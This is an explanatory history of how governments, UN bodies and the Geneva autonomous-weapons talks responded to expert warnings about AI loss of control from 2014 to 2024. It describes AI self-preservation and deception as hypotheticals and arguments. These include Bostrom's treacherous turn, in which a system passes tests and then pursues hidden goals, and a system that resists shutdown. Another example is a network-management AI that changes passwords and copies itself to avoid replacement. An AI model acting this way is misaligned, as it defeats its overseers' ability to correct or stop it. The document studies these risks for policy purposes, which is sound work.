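# How foreign ministries received early expert warnings about existential risk from AI, 2014 to 2024

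## The warnings and how ministries could respond

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems could cause human extinction, or permanently and drastically destroy humanity's potential. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, early figures in computing, worried that machines might escape human control. This concern reached a wide audience in 2014, when the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published a book about it and four well-known scientists wrote about it in the press. Over the next ten years, researchers raised it with foreign ministries, defence ministries and the United Nations.

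Those institutions had many other reasons to think about AI. They held meetings and wrote documents about disinformation, cyberattacks and weapons that select their own targets. A state can take all of these seriously and still ignore the possibility that people might lose the ability to stop AI systems.

### The terms

The usual definition of existential risk, from Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), is a risk that intelligent life from Earth dies out early or permanently loses most of its potential. Extinction is one of four forms he lists. In the other three, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, reaches it in a hopelessly flawed form, or reaches it and then ruins its prospects. A future in which people live under machines they cannot remove could therefore count as an existential catastrophe.

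Bostrom drew on the philosopher Derek Parfit to explain why existential risks belong in a separate class. Parfit compared a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people with one that kills everybody. He held that the difference between those two wars is much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only extinction prevents all later generations from existing.

A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large-scale harm from which humanity could recover. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the UN's disaster risk office, define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least a tenth of the world's population or changes humanity's course. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed about 5.4 per cent on the highest estimate, so it falls below the numerical threshold. Official texts tend to use "catastrophic" far more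 loosely.

Superintelligence means an AI system that outperforms humans at all relevant intellectual tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that matches humans at most of them, but usage varies. For example, *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) uses AGI for a system superior to humans in virtually every cognitive capacity, which most people would call superintelligence. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend.

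Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review led by Yoshua Bengio with experts from some thirty countries, defines it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) broadened this definition slightly to include cases where people could regain control at extreme cost. Both editions distinguish an active form, in which the systems undermine control, from a passive one, in which people gradually lose control by handing over too many decisions. The early warnings concerned the active form.

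Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, such as a terrorist group using an AI model to help design a pathogen. The remedy is to stop those users or deny them the tool. Loss of control can happen without anyone intending harm. For example, a laboratory might give an AI system an ordinary research goal, and the system might copy itself to outside computers so that nobody can interrupt the work. Arresting people would not help in that case.

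Misuse and loss of control are sometimes hard to separate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a person could instruct a system to undermine human control, in which case misuse would cause the loss of control. *Misalignment or misuse?* argues that a system that faithfully obeys its users will also obey malicious ones, so progress on alignment could make misuse easier. A government's work on one of these dangers may do nothing to reduce the other.

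### The argument in three steps

**AI may come to exceed human ability.** *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of Bostrom's book, sets out his argument, which starts from hardware and software. People can copy and edit a digital mind and give it more memory and processing power, none of which is easy with a brain. Bostrom also thought the rise could be fast. He described the rate of growth in intelligence as the effort that goes into improving a system divided by the difficulty of improving it. Once a system does its own AI research, each gain in ability adds to that effort and can speed up further growth.

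This was the part that other researchers attacked first. Brundage reports three objections:

- The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence is a bundle of many separate skills, so no single project could race far ahead of the rest of the world.
- Katja Grace, an AI forecaster, found surprisingly little evidence that more spending on a technology reliably speeds its progress.
- Bengio suspected that growing complexity might put up a wall which machines would hit as humans do.

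These objections are mainly about how fast AI might improve and how capable it might become. Hanson's and Grace's objections still allow for a slower route to the same outcome, in which AI systems surpass their overseers over decades and in many laboratories at once.

**An AI's goals may differ from ours.** Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, because intelligence measures how well an agent reaches its goals, not what they are. A being as clever as Einstein could want only to count blades of grass. Greater intelligence therefore doesn't guarantee good intentions, and good intentions are hard to specify. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that, told to clean up as much dirt as possible, dumps its container and cleans up the same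 dirt again and again. Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong suggested that an AI ordered to keep people "safe and happy" might put them in concrete coffins on heroin drips.

**A more capable system may be impossible to correct.** An agent can reach nearly any goal more easily if it stays switched on, keeps its goal unchanged and has more resources. Russell and colleagues concluded that a system choosing the best actions for its task would rationally avoid being switched off or having the way it decides substantially changed. They thought it feasible to design systems without this tendency, which researchers call corrigible, but the work had barely begun. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from his book, describes what Bostrom called the treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well while it is weak, passes its tests in a closed environment, and acts on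 its real goals only when nobody can stop it.

The treacherous turn makes the argument unusually hard for governments to handle because officials normally wait for incidents before regulating. Both safe and dangerous systems would be expected to behave well in tests, so the absence of incidents is weak evidence of safety. Sceptics can fairly object that an argument is hard to refute when reassuring evidence counts so little against it. Experts still disagree about the whole argument. Some think AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time, while others consider extinction plausible.

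### Four warnings, 2014 to 2023

The physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell warned in The Independent on 1 May 2014 that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. They distinguished misuse from loss of control, writing that the effect of AI depends in the short term on who controls it and in the long term "on whether it can be controlled at all". They complained that hardly anyone outside four small non-profit institutes was studying the problem. The only diplomatic matter they mentioned was a proposed treaty against autonomous weapons, which they treated as a near-term issue.

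Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out the same year, and Bill Gates and Elon Musk recommended it. It was the fullest statement of the warning, but diplomats would have found little in it to act on. Brundage, who admired the book, judged its chapters on society and strategy "fairly abstract" and short on concrete proposals. Bostrom thought human-level machine intelligence had a fair chance of arriving by mid-century, which put the danger many electoral terms away.

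The Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit organisation that works on large-scale technological risks, released the open letter *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) on 11 January 2015, according to *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015). More than 8,000 people signed it, among them Hawking, Musk, the founders of the AI company DeepMind and leading academics such as Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun. The letter was mild. It recommended more research, stating that AI systems "must do what we want them to do", and did not mention extinction. The argument about shutdown and superintelligence was in the attached research agenda, which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark later published under the same title. They compared spending on the research to home insurance, arguing that a more than negligible chance of very capable AI was enough to justify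 a modest premium. An official who read only the letter could reasonably have taken it for a call to fund better engineering.

The fourth warning was a single blunt sentence that called reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it on 30 May 2023, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Bengio had doubted Bostrom's premises in 2015. The signatories of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* also included people whom diplomats would recognise, such as Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Governments began to speak differently about AI that year, although how much the statement contributed is disputed. It didn't explain how AI could cause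 extinction, so a government could agree with every word while thinking only of terrorists with engineered viruses.

### What a foreign ministry can do with a warning

A foreign ministry conducts a state's relations with other states. It has few engineers and usually no authority over technology companies at home. What it can do with a warning comes down to a handful of things:

- It can fund a study by a university or think tank.
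- It can host a briefing, in the capital or at its mission to the UN.
- Its minister or ambassador can raise the matter in a speech.
- It can negotiate a text with other states, from a loose declaration to a treaty.
- It can join them in creating a body, such as an expert panel.

A study or briefing commits a ministry to very little, because the ministry can thank the experts and take no further action. A speech publicly associates the state with the idea. A negotiated text needs the consent of other states, and under consensus rules the most reluctant delegation has a strong influence on the wording, which is why phrases such as "safe and trustworthy" are so often adopted.

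*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) describes a race in which developers neglect safety because each wants to be first. No state can end such a race alone, so it is the kind of problem diplomacy exists for. But the paper also presents superintelligence as a "controversial and speculative" prospect, and a diplomat who had to defend every line to a minister would have noticed that wording.

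The decision on how to respond often lies outside the foreign ministry. Sundaram and Mani observe that states govern extreme risks hazard by hazard, and that nobody can say with certainty who is responsible for the worst cases. AI had no department of its own in 2014. Science and industry ministries knew the researchers and managed the grants, while defence ministries had the main interest in military uses. An issue that crosses so many departments tends to end up with the president's or prime minister's office, which also runs summits. Diplomats may therefore read out a position that others wrote, and their silence may only mean that another department is responsible, so a state's response can't be judged by its foreign ministry alone.

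Departments also compete over what kind of problem AI is. In the 1990s, Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and other scholars of the Copenhagen School developed the concept of securitization, which means presenting an issue as a security threat so that exceptional measures seem justified. They argued that this succeeds only if the audience accepts it. The comparison with nuclear war in 2023 was a securitizing move, whatever its signatories intended. Such a move can win a leader's attention and a budget, but it can also put AI under institutions accustomed to secrecy and rivalry, which would intensify the race that worried Bostrom and his colleagues.

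### Heard, named, accepted, acted on

Four steps measure how far a state took up the loss-of-control warning. Each has a test that a reader can apply to documents.

| Step | Test | What falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Heard | A dated record shows that the state's officials received the argument, for instance in a briefing or a study they paid for | Officials attended a general event on AI |
| Named | A government document or official speech describes loss of control as a possible danger | The government speaks only of misuse, bias or weapons |
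| Accepted in an agreed text | The state adopts, together with other states, a text that refers to the danger | The text calls for "safe" AI and leaves the danger out |
| Acted on | The state spends money, creates a body, makes a rule or changes its own conduct, and its stated reasons include loss of control | The state promises more talks, or sets up a body that deals with misuse alone |

A government that describes the danger but judges it remote still counts as having named it, and that judgement is worth recording. States do not always take these steps in order. One may set up a research institute at home before any international text exists, while another signs a declaration that its hosts drafted and never raises the subject again.

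Action on a warning is the hardest step to establish, because governments seldom act for only one reason. A useful check is whether the measure would look the same if misuse were the only worry. The phrase "human control" also needs care. In talks on autonomous weapons it means a person's authority over the use of force, while in wider AI texts it means the ability to oversee and stop a system. An ambassador who insists that a human must approve a missile strike may therefore be unaware of Bostrom's argument.

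## Two early briefings: New York and Helsinki

In October 2015 Bostrom and Tegmark told diplomats at the UN's headquarters in New York that AI might escape human control. A few months later Finland's foreign ministry was paying researchers linked to Bostrom's institute in Oxford to study what diplomacy could do about existential risk. Officials clearly heard the warning about loss of control in both cases, but neither case led to a measure against it, partly because of what the researchers asked for.

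### A talk on AI at a weapons event

The New York meeting was a side event, a type of meeting that delegations organise on the margins of the General Assembly and that takes no decisions. Georgia's UN mission held it with the UN Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute (UNICRI). The main subject was chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. With UNICRI's help, Georgia had become the first country to adopt a national action plan against them, and it wanted to help other governments write their own. According to UNICRI's *CBRN National Action Plans* (2015), 130 people from more than 65 countries attended.

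Georgia and UNICRI had presented the same plans at an event during the 2014 General Assembly. UNICRI's *High-level Side Event at the Sixty-ninth Session* gives the event's title, which did not mention AI. In 2015 the organisers added "the Emergence of Artificial Intelligence" to the title and a briefing on AI to the programme.

Their reason was that, as UNICRI explained, autonomous systems would appeal to terrorists as a way of delivering CBRN materials. The worry had some basis in recent events. *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics at the United Nations* (Beridze 2016), the slides for a later talk by UNICRI policy adviser Irakli Beridze, describes two of them. In April 2015 a drone carrying radioactive material had landed on the roof of the Japanese prime minister's office, and over the preceding winter French authorities had repeatedly reported drones flying over nuclear sites at night.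 In cases like these the danger comes from the person who sends the machine, which is only a vehicle. UNICRI's director, Cindy Smith, spoke at the event of a collective responsibility to "prevent the deliberate misuse of new breakthroughs".

The AI briefing came almost two hours into the recording. Tegmark spoke first, for about twenty minutes, on "how to avoid AI risk" (Tegmark, 2015, *AI safety at the United Nations*). The technology news site Gizmodo reported that both men expected AI to bring great benefits but warned that it could quickly get out of control and turn against people.

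Bostrom's talk was a short version of his book. He defined existential risk and told the delegates that over the next hundred years human activity threatened humanity's future far more than natural disasters did. People had survived earthquakes, plagues and asteroid strikes, he said, but this century would bring entirely new dangers, most of them from future technologies. He then turned to superintelligence and the problem of keeping it under control, which he called the control problem. He said that some obvious solutions fail on closer examination. (One is testing a system in isolation, which he distrusts because of the treacherous turn.) The problem was still unsolved, he said, and people would need to solve it before they built such a system.

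According to Gizmodo, Bostrom ended by recommending a field of research on the control problem that would attract the best mathematicians and computer scientists. He also wanted safety researchers and AI developers to work closely together, and everyone with a long-range AI project to commit to developing superintelligence for the common good of humanity. He proposed no treaty, UN body or resolution, so although a government could help pay for the research, there was little else for a diplomat to do.

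This may have been deliberate. In a discussion on the web forum LessWrong titled *Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom speak about AI risk at UN*, one commenter recalled Bostrom saying earlier that policy could not yet help with AI, except perhaps through more funding, though it could help with other existential risks. The recollection is second-hand, but it fits what he asked for in New York. Another commenter was delighted that "the global elite" was now taking the problem seriously, though an invitation to a side event is weak evidence of that.

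Gizmodo put the meeting on 14 October, but UNICRI and a notice from Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute give 7 October. Oxford Martin School's *Nick Bostrom sets out threats from future technologies at UN meeting* (2015) appeared on 12 October and placed the event in the previous week, so 7 October is correct. The wrong date probably comes from Tegmark's note, which he posted on 14 October.

### The centre in The Hague

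UNICRI kept working on AI, mostly in connection with weapons and crime. On 30 November 2015 it held a lunchtime event in The Hague for members of the treaty banning chemical weapons. The programme, in Hague Security Delta's *Conference of States Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2015), began with a live display of remotely piloted aircraft. At the General Assembly a year after Bostrom's talk, UNICRI discussed new technologies again, at an event on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks and counter-terrorism that included a speaker from the computing company 1QBit.

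Some of the original warning remained. Speaking in The Hague in November 2016, Beridze showed the drones over Tokyo and the French nuclear sites, and then a slide headed "An Existential Risk?". The next slide was about the international legal framework. The question mark fairly reflects UNICRI's position, which was to mention the argument without endorsing it.

Smith had announced on 29 September 2016 that UNICRI was opening the first centre for AI and robotics in the UN system. According to UNICRI's page on the centre, she described its aim as a better understanding of "the risk-benefit duality" of these technologies, through coordination, awareness-raising, and collecting and sharing knowledge. The Dutch government and the city of The Hague supported the centre. Smith and a Dutch ambassador signed the agreement to host it on 7 September 2017 (UNICRI, 2017), and the agreement entered into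 force the same day, according to the Dutch treaty database (Verdragenbank, *Host State Agreement*, 2017). The centre formally launched on 10 July 2019 (UNICRI, 2019).

UNICRI has dated the start of its AI programme to both 2014 and 2015, so it is uncertain whether the centre grew out of Bostrom's talk. If the 2014 date is right, the talk was a result of the programme rather than its cause.

UNICRI lists the centre's main themes since 2017 as the uses of AI in law enforcement, respect for human rights, responsible innovation, and malicious use by criminals and terrorists. A crime research institute would have chosen much the same themes even if Bostrom had never come to New York. The Netherlands therefore helped create a body that deals with AI, but this did not amount to acting on the warning about loss of control.

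### Finland pays for a study

Finland went further than Georgia by paying for research on existential risk itself. Its foreign ministry funded the Global Priorities Project, which Bostrom's institute ran jointly with the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes evidence-based ways of doing good. The funding led to *Existential Risk: Diplomacy and Governance* (2017), by Sebastian Farquhar and five co-authors. Finland was a plausible sponsor because its parliament already had a committee responsible for the future, which the report cites as one model for representing later generations.

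Work began with a workshop in Oxford on 8 and 9 February 2016. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, twenty academics and policy-makers came from Britain, the United States, Germany, Finland and Sweden, diplomats among them. The organisers asked for concrete objectives that somebody could reach in five to ten years, and the participants produced more than 140. They then ranked them in two sessions, one on impact and one on how easy progress would be. Three came out on top:

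- a series of side events on existential risk at conferences such as Davos or the Munich Security Conference
- a prize of one million dollars for alternative food supplies
- international scenario planning for engineered pandemics

Many of the other highly rated measures also aimed to build capacity, for example by funding research or making important people more aware of the problem. Participants often gave lower ratings to measures that would reduce a risk directly, such as persuading a large country to stockpile six months of food and fertiliser. The institute suggested that the participants' expertise may have biased the ratings, or that strategies against existential risk may have been at an early stage. Both explanations are credible. Researchers and diplomats know how to run research programmes and conferences, but few have experience of stockpiling food.

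The project held three workshops, in Oxford and at the ministry in Helsinki. It also included meetings at the office of Finland's president and with policy planning and arms control staff. More than fifty researchers and policy-makers helped to choose the final recommendations. The ministry gave the project money, time and advice over many months, which is much stronger evidence that it heard the warnings than attendance at a side event would be.

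### What the ministry learned about AI

The study's survey of the leading existential risks has a short entry on AI, alongside entries on nuclear war, extreme climate change, engineered pandemics, global totalitarianism and natural disasters such as asteroids. Farquhar and his co-authors wrote that many experts saw a significant chance of superintelligence within the next century, relying on a 2014 survey of AI experts by the philosopher Vincent Müller and Bostrom. The median expert put the chance of human-level AI by 2040 at 50 per cent, and the chance that superintelligence would follow within thirty years of that at 75 per cent. Multiplying the two gives a better than one in three chance of superintelligence by 2070, although medians from separate questions do not strictly combine in this way. Farquhar and his co-authors warned that the sample was small, that the choice of experts may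 have skewed it and that such opinions are unreliable. They concluded only that the possibility "ought to be taken seriously".

The academics described two ways in which superintelligence could add to existential risk. It could make other dangers worse, by upsetting the political balance between states or by helping people create other dangerous technologies. It could also do grave harm through unintended consequences, because a system so opaque and powerful might be hard to keep working for human good. If it arrived before researchers had solved the technical problems of safe design, it could "itself constitute an existential risk". This outlines the loss-of-control argument but omits the steps about shutdown and deception. The ministry had paid for the text, but the academics wrote it, so Finland had received the warning but had not yet stated it in its own name.

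The authors also explained why governments do so little about existential risks in general. Reducing such a risk is a global public good. A country that pays for it bears the full cost but receives only a small part of the benefit, so each country has a reason to wait for the others. Most of the people who would benefit do not exist yet and have no vote. The authors added that new technologies, including machine superintelligence, pose a further difficulty because few existing instruments fit them and nobody knows what new ones should look like. They compared this to the position governments were in when nuclear weapons first appeared.

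People tend to judge a danger by how easily they can recall an example, and there is no example of human extinction. They are also bad at responding to scale. In a 1992 experiment, researchers asked three groups how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The groups answered $80, $78 and $88 respectively. An official may likewise treat human extinction as about as serious as a bad flood.

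The authors countered this pessimism with the example of the Montreal Protocol, a treaty limiting chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which came into force in 1989. Nearly every state ratified it, although living people bore the costs and many of the benefits went to later generations. The case is encouraging but a weak guide to AI, because scientists had already measured the damage to the ozone layer and the chemicals gave no state a decisive advantage over its rivals. A government that holds back its AI developers may fear falling behind in both wealth and arms. The authors admitted that many existential risks might be much harder to resolve. They also noted that international action often follows a shared trauma, as the protection of civilians in the Geneva Conventions followed the Second World War, and that with an existential risk such an event "might well come too late".

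### From 107 ideas to three

The study's appendix describes how the team chose its recommendations.

| Stage | Ideas left | How the team arrived at them |
|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming | 107 | The authors, the February workshop and a joint session in June 2016 with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk all contributed proposals |
| First selection | 17 | The team removed unsuitable ideas, and its members independently scored the rest for difficulty, value and the resources already devoted to them. They kept the top 15 and added two from categories that had dropped out |
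| Closer study | 6 | The team examined each idea's mechanism, likely effect, timescale and institutions |
| Specialist advice | 3 | The team consulted experts in each field and took feedback from a workshop |

The February workshop alone had produced more than 140 objectives, so the team had probably merged or cut some before it counted 107.

The six proposals on the shortlist were to plan for engineered pandemics, support a new World Bank fund for pandemic emergencies, govern geoengineering, increase research funding, build international attention to existential risk, and have scientific publishers agree not to print dangerous findings. The World Bank fund became a side note in the pandemic chapter. The team dropped the publishers' agreement partly because export controls might already serve the same purpose. It dropped the research funding proposal after feedback from a workshop.

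That left three recommendations. The international community should develop rules for research into solar geoengineering (cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight back into space). It should plan and rehearse its response to severe engineered pandemics. It should also build attention to existential risk. This last recommendation combined several ideas from the list of 17, including courses for diplomats, lobbying the UN and a UN centre on existential risk.

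None of the 17 ideas was specific to AI. Some would have helped incidentally, such as a forecasting body or protection for responsible whistleblowers, but both of these were dropped in the next round of selection. The study did not explain the omission, which is striking because it listed superintelligence among the gravest dangers to humanity.

The selection rules probably explain much of it. The team excluded ideas that were "not relevant to the international community", such as those that mattered mostly to one research community. Nearly everything experts wanted to do about loss of control in 2016 fit that description. Bostrom had asked the delegates in New York for technical research, and the Future of Life Institute's open letter had also called for it. More money for research was therefore the only finalist that matched what AI safety researchers were requesting, and it was the one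 that was dropped because of feedback from the workshop.

Yet the field's immaturity cannot be the whole explanation, because geoengineering was immature too. It received only about $11 million a year in research funding, and the authors conceded that nobody could know in advance how the technology would turn out. They still recommended that diplomats learn about it early, with a view to codes of conduct, and they could have recommended the same for AI. The difference may be that geoengineering already had material for diplomats to work with. Researchers had drafted a set of principles and a code of conduct, and some were calling for governance. AI had no equivalent that addressed loss of control.

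Another passage suggests a further motive for caution. The authors warned that efforts to raise awareness are very difficult to "take back" and that the way people first present a risk matters a great deal. They advised against approaches that might alienate "the research and technology communities", whose help would be essential in managing the risks. They were writing about existential risks in general, but the advice applied especially to AI, where leading researchers doubted the premises of the warning. A foreign ministry that denounced superintelligence in 2017 might have lost the cooperation of the only people able to make it safe. But this caution also gave ministries less reason to think about the subject.

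### What became of the proposals

The study was launched at the Finnish embassy in London in early 2017, and by then AI had almost disappeared from its publicity. The University of Oxford's announcement, *World leaders warned of existential risks in new report*, named pandemics, extreme climate change and nuclear war as three of the most pressing risks and did not mention AI. John Halstead, one of the co-authors, told the student newspaper Cherwell that the aim was "to suggest things diplomats can do about existential risks". His examples in the article, *World is facing existential risk, says Oxford University report* (2017), ranged from climate change to volcanoes and asteroids, and also left out AI.

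The most ambitious proposal was a UN office for existential risk reduction. Farquhar and his co-authors suggested starting with a small team inside an existing body, such as the UN's disaster risk office or its humanitarian office, and making it independent as it grew. It would coordinate between agencies and warn of new dangers. They cautioned that a weak office might lead everybody else to assume the problem was no longer theirs, and that it would need steady funding and perhaps a member state to promote it. By the end of 2024 the UN had no such office. The disaster risk office did take up the subject eight years after the proposal, in the review by Sundaram and Mani.

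The authors also suggested a General Assembly resolution acknowledging the possibility of human extinction. They considered the Security Council as another venue but doubted that its mandate extended that far. They expected a resolution to have little direct effect and valued it mainly as something negotiators could cite later. The closest result was a declaration on future generations that UN member states adopted in 2024. A separate idea, a UN high commissioner for future generations, had already stalled by the time the study came out. The authors recognized this risk and warned that too many reports "end up gathering dust in cabinets".

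Their institute, the Future of Humanity Institute, did not last either, closing in 2024. It reported that Oxford's philosophy faculty froze its fundraising and hiring from 2020.

Finland's foreign ministry returned to AI with a different focus in March 2025, when it held a roundtable on AI and international security with Aalto University. The foreign minister, Elina Valtonen, opened the event (Valtonen 2025, *Opening Remarks by Minister Elina Valtonen at the Helsinki Roundtable*). In August 2026 she warned Finland's ambassadors that AI could cause widespread destruction, but her main theme, according to Vänttilä (2026) in *Varoitus diplomaateille*, was that whoever controls computing power, data, energy, chips and the best models gains a new kind of power. The ministry then appointed an expert group to work mainly on security and strategic competitiveness (Ministry for Foreign Affairs of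 Finland, *Foreign Minister Valtonen to appoint expert group*). The group reported on 30 November 2026, and one of its recommendations was to prepare fifty sites for data centres (Demokraatti 2026, *Tuore tekoälyraportti kehottaa Suomea valmistelemaan 50 aluetta datakeskushankkeille*).

The warning about control came from another part of the Finnish state, the presidency. On 21 September 2026 President Alexander Stubb and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched an appeal to keep the most advanced AI models under humanity's control. Twenty-two leaders from twenty countries had joined it, according to *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), referred to capable AI systems that had recently circumvented the safeguards in their own tests,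 evidence of a kind that nobody could have shown the foreign ministry in 2016.

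## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Diplomats in Geneva have discussed AI every year since 2014, in talks about weapons that choose their own targets. By contrast, the New York briefing was a single event, and Finland's study ended with a book launch. The Geneva talks made "human control" a familiar phrase in foreign ministries years before most governments had anything to say about advanced AI. The diplomats used the phrase to mean control over weapons and seldom applied it to AI more broadly.

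### How the forum works

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1981 treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Its members can add a protocol on a particular weapon, as they did for blinding lasers. It has 128 parties, including all the major military powers, according to a briefing by the Dutch government. Their membership is the forum's main attraction but also its main handicap, because the parties decide by consensus and one state can block the rest. In November 2024 the annual meeting lost much of its first day because Russia blocked the rules of procedure, according to *First CCW meeting after UNGA resolution maintains status quo* (2024), a report by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups.

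The first, informal meeting opened on 13 May 2014, less than two weeks after Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek warned in The Independent that people might be unable to control AI at all. Delegations agreed on very little. France and the United States thought it was too early even to define the weapons, according to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. The main point of agreement was that people must keep meaningful control over targeting and attack decisions, according to *Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda*, by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will.

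After two more informal meetings, the parties decided in 2016 to set up a Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS). Any party could take part, and campaign groups could attend. The group could only explore the subject and recommend options. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin explain in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems* that states deliberately kept the mandate broad because, after three years, they still disagreed about what the problem was. The first session, due in August 2017, was delayed until November because a few states had not paid their UN contributions.

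### The researchers' letters

Several people who had warned about superintelligence also wrote to governments about autonomous weapons. On 28 July 2015 Russell and the Australian computer scientist Toby Walsh presented an open letter on these weapons at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. The Future of Life Institute, which had released the letter on beneficial AI six months earlier, helped organise the new letter. Hawking, Musk and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind signed it. So did Jaan Tallinn and Huw Price, co-founders of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, according to CSER's *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015).

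The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) calls for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", a much smaller request than a solution to the control problem. The letter is about what people would do with such weapons and does not discuss machines pursuing aims of their own. It argues that once one major power pushed ahead, others would follow, and that because the weapons need no rare materials, they would become cheap enough for terrorists, dictators and warlords. The signatories also worried that a public backlash against AI weapons could damage the rest of their field.

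Walsh told Communications of the ACM (2015) that the letter was meant to "help move the UN talks along", and two years later he credited it with helping to start the formal talks. Governments had already been meeting for more than a year when the letter appeared, though it may have helped start the formal talks.

The second letter, released on 20 August 2017, was addressed to the Geneva forum itself. According to the press release, Future of Life Institute's *Killer robots* (2017), 116 founders of AI and robotics companies from 26 countries signed it, including Musk, Hassabis, Russell, Hinton and Bengio. In the letter, Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), the founders asked states to prevent an arms race, protect civilians from misuse and "find a way to protect us all from these dangers", but did not use the word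 "ban". The press release did demand a ban, and Fortune (2017) noticed the difference at the time. The founders came closest to mentioning loss of control when they referred to weapons "hacked to behave in undesirable ways", which would be the fault of a human attacker.

Ryan Gariepy, the robotics executive who signed first, said in the press release that autonomous weapons were about to arrive, unlike other forms of AI "which still remain in the realm of science fiction". This argument suited arms control diplomats, who could copy the treaties on chemical and biological weapons and were dealing with a technology that researchers expected within years. But an ambassador who took the advice of the world's best-known AI researchers in 2017 could reasonably have concluded that machines escaping human control were science fiction. In 2023 Hinton, Bengio and Hassabis signed the statement on the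 risk of extinction from AI.

### The guiding principles of 2019

The expert group met for ten days in 2018 under an Indian ambassador, Amandeep Singh Gill, and agreed on ten "possible" guiding principles. In 2019 it dropped the word "possible" and added an eleventh principle, on the interaction between people and machines. The treaty's parties adopted all eleven that November, but they are not binding. Under the principles, the law of war applies in full to these weapons, and states should consider the danger of hacking and of terrorists acquiring the weapons.

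Principle (b) is the best known: "Human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons systems must be retained". The reason given is that accountability cannot pass to a machine. This is a legal concern, because a person must be able to answer for an unlawful killing.

Two of the other principles made it harder to bring up superintelligence. One is that states should not anthropomorphize these technologies when they make policy, which is sensible because it stops a government from blaming a robot for a war crime. Bostrom's argument depends on machines having goals, though not human feelings, and a diplomat could easily have mistaken it for the anthropomorphism that the group had just ruled out. The other principle is that nothing done under the treaty should hamper progress in peaceful uses of the technology. The researchers who warned about loss of control were worried mainly about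 general systems from civilian laboratories, whose work this principle protects.

Delegates dropped "human control" as a stand-alone term during the final drafting of the 2019 report. According to Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin, most states wanted to keep it, but the United States preferred "human judgement" and insisted on removing it. Brazil and Costa Rica objected. Acheson (2019) recorded in *While a few countries control the CCW, we risk losing control* that the last session ended at 03:08. The difficulty of agreeing on wording had been visible a year earlier, when Gill drew up a list of four verbs, six qualifiers and eight nouns for delegates to combine. The list allowed 192 phrases, from "ensuring meaningful human control" to "preserving sufficient human participation".

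### Two meanings of human control

Suppose an army sends an armed quadcopter over a town with instructions to attack anyone carrying a rifle, and it kills a man who has one. No person decided that this man should die, so human control in the Geneva sense is missing. But the drone has followed its instructions, its battery will soon run out, and the army can stop using the rest of the fleet. A state can fix the problem by requiring an operator to approve each target, or by limiting where and for how long the drone may fly.

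Suppose a company uses a general AI system to run its computer network. The system has no weapon, and the staff approved every task they gave it. When they decide to replace it, they find that it has changed the passwords and copied itself elsewhere, because it can't keep the network running if somebody switches it off. Human control in the wider sense is missing because nobody can stop the system, and a rule about approving targets would make no difference.

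A state can keep humans in control of its weapons without being able to shut down its AI systems, and vice versa. It could require an officer's signature for every missile launch while one of its laboratories builds an AI system that nobody can switch off, or it could let an AI system that people can always switch off choose targets.

The two meanings come closest on the question of whether an operator can intervene after launch. According to the GGE on LAWS's *Chair's summary of the discussion of the 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* (2019), several delegations hold that human control depends on the ability to intervene. Others reply that every weapon passes a point after which nobody can intervene, which is true of an ordinary artillery shell. In these discussions, intervention fails because a radio link breaks or events move too fast. Russell and his colleagues had described a different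 failure, in which the system has a reason to prevent people from intervening.

### Machines that change their own targets

Some delegates raised concerns close to the original warning. The fullest record is the *Chair's summary of the discussion* (GGE on LAWS, 2018), which covers the April session. Delegates discussed machines capable of "self-learning and self-evolution", which might redefine their own targets. They said an autonomous system must not become able to repurpose itself automatically and repeatedly, and an operator must always be able to step in. They also considered whether a "stop button" should be part of the definition.

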